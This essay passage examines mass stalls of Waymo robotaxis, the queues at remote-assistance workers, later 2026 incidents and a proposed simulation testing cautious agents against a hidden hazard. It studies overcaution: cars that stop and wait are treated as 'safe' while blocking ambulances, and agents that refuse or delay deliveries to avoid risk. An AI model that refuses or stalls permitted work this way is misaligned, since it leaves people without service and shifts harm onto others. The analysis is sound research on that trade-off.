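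City supervisors held a hearing in March 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that Waymo had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figure of 1,593 counts stops, and some cars must have stopped more than once.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Each car's request may have been sensible by itself, but the trouble came from hundreds of cars making the same request to the same people.

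### Why the delays grow so quickly

Theories of asking for help usually describe one agent with a mentor who answers immediately. In the earlier example, a pessimistic robot asked before about 3 percent of trips. If 800 such robots each decided independently whether to ask before their next trip, about 24 would ask, and rarely more than 40. If one event confused them all, as many as 800 could ask.

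In an invented example, 800 cars share 20 remote workers, who each take a minute to answer a request. Together the workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour. A stopped car makes no new requests, so the backlog grows only until the cars still driving send a total of 1,200 requests an hour.

| Cars | Requests per hour of driving | Cars driving | Cars stopped | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
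| 800 | 0.5 | 793 | 7 | 1 minute |
| 800 | 2 | 600 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 800 | 4 | 300 | 500 | 25 minutes |
| 1,600 | 2 | 600 | 1,000 | 50 minutes |

In the last row, the company has doubled its fleet without hiring more workers, and every additional car ends up stopped. A company could therefore handle small outages for years and still fail in a large one. The table leaves out how stopped cars affect each other. Bryant Walker Smith, in a commentary for Stanford CIS, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have to free them in a particular order. This is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

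Stopping also counts as safe only in a model that leaves out its effects on other people. A car that waits at a junction avoids a collision, but it may be blocking an ambulance. If every plan that involves waiting counts as harmless, more pessimism about driving will lead to more stopped cars.

Waymo did not report in either of its accounts how often a remote worker told a car not to go, so it is hard to tell how much the confirmations improved safety. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need to ask less often. In effect, its engineers added a state to the model after the power cut. This should help in the next one, but it does little for other kinds of emergency.

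There had been an earlier warning here too. According to the SFMTA, dispatchers called the Waymo hotline five times during an emergency on 8 June 2025, spending a total of 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response.

### Further trouble in 2026

ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymo cars stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and needed towing, and one carrying passengers drove over a lit firework, though nobody was hurt. The cause was different from December's, but again many cars had the same problem at once.

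On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo had tracked the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at around 11 am. At least two cars still got stuck, one of them blocking a flooded junction. Unlike a power cut, the storm was forecast, so Waymo could reduce the number of cars exposed to the flooding.

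Too little caution also has consequences. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways that same week, after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

### A test with one hazard withheld

An experiment could measure when warnings come and how much caution reduces performance. DR-FREE's rover had every obstacle in its cost function, and the infra-Bayesian agent had the trap among its hypotheses, so those tests could not show what happens when an agent has no representation of a hazard.

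The test could use the two-route delivery task in simulation, with one agent for each position and an ordinary active inference agent for comparison. All would have the same sensors, preferences and past trips. A separate team would choose a hazard after the designers had finished their agents, so that the designers could not unintentionally prepare for it. The team would also check that the hazard appeared in none of the agents' models, cost functions or lists of candidates.

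Each agent would then work in three versions of the warehouse. In the first, the hazard causes four near misses for every injury. In the second, it causes injuries without any near misses. In the third, the short route is safe. The main score would be the number of injuries before the agent first detects the hazard, whether by raising an alarm, adding a state, asking for help or abandoning the route. The other score would be the number of deliveries the agent refuses or delays.

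An agent that refuses every delivery would injure nobody, so injuries have to be compared between agents that refuse equally often. Most of the methods have a setting that controls their caution, such as the radius of an uncertainty set or the threshold of an alarm. The researchers would run each agent at several settings to match the refusal rates. About 80 runs per agent would usually be enough to distinguish a method that warns before the first injury 80 percent of the time from one that does so 60 percent of the time.

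If warnings usually come before harm, the agents that grow or test their models should do well in the first warehouse while refusing few deliveries. In the second, they should do no better than the ordinary agent until someone is hurt. Worst-case planning and pessimism would be worth using if they prevented injuries in the second warehouse without making the agent refuse most deliveries in the third. If they prevented injuries only by making the agent avoid every route with few recorded trips, a simple rule that counts trips would work as well.

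Measuring the delays caused by asking for help needs a second version of the test, with several hundred robots and a fixed number of human helpers. Partway through, the lights would fail everywhere, and the score would include how long stopped robots delayed an ambulance. One group of robots would stop and wait for an answer, as Waymo's cars did. Another would first move to a place where they blocked nobody. A third would pool identical questions so that one answer served the whole fleet. Pooling should greatly shorten the queue, but a single wrong answer would send every robot into the same danger.
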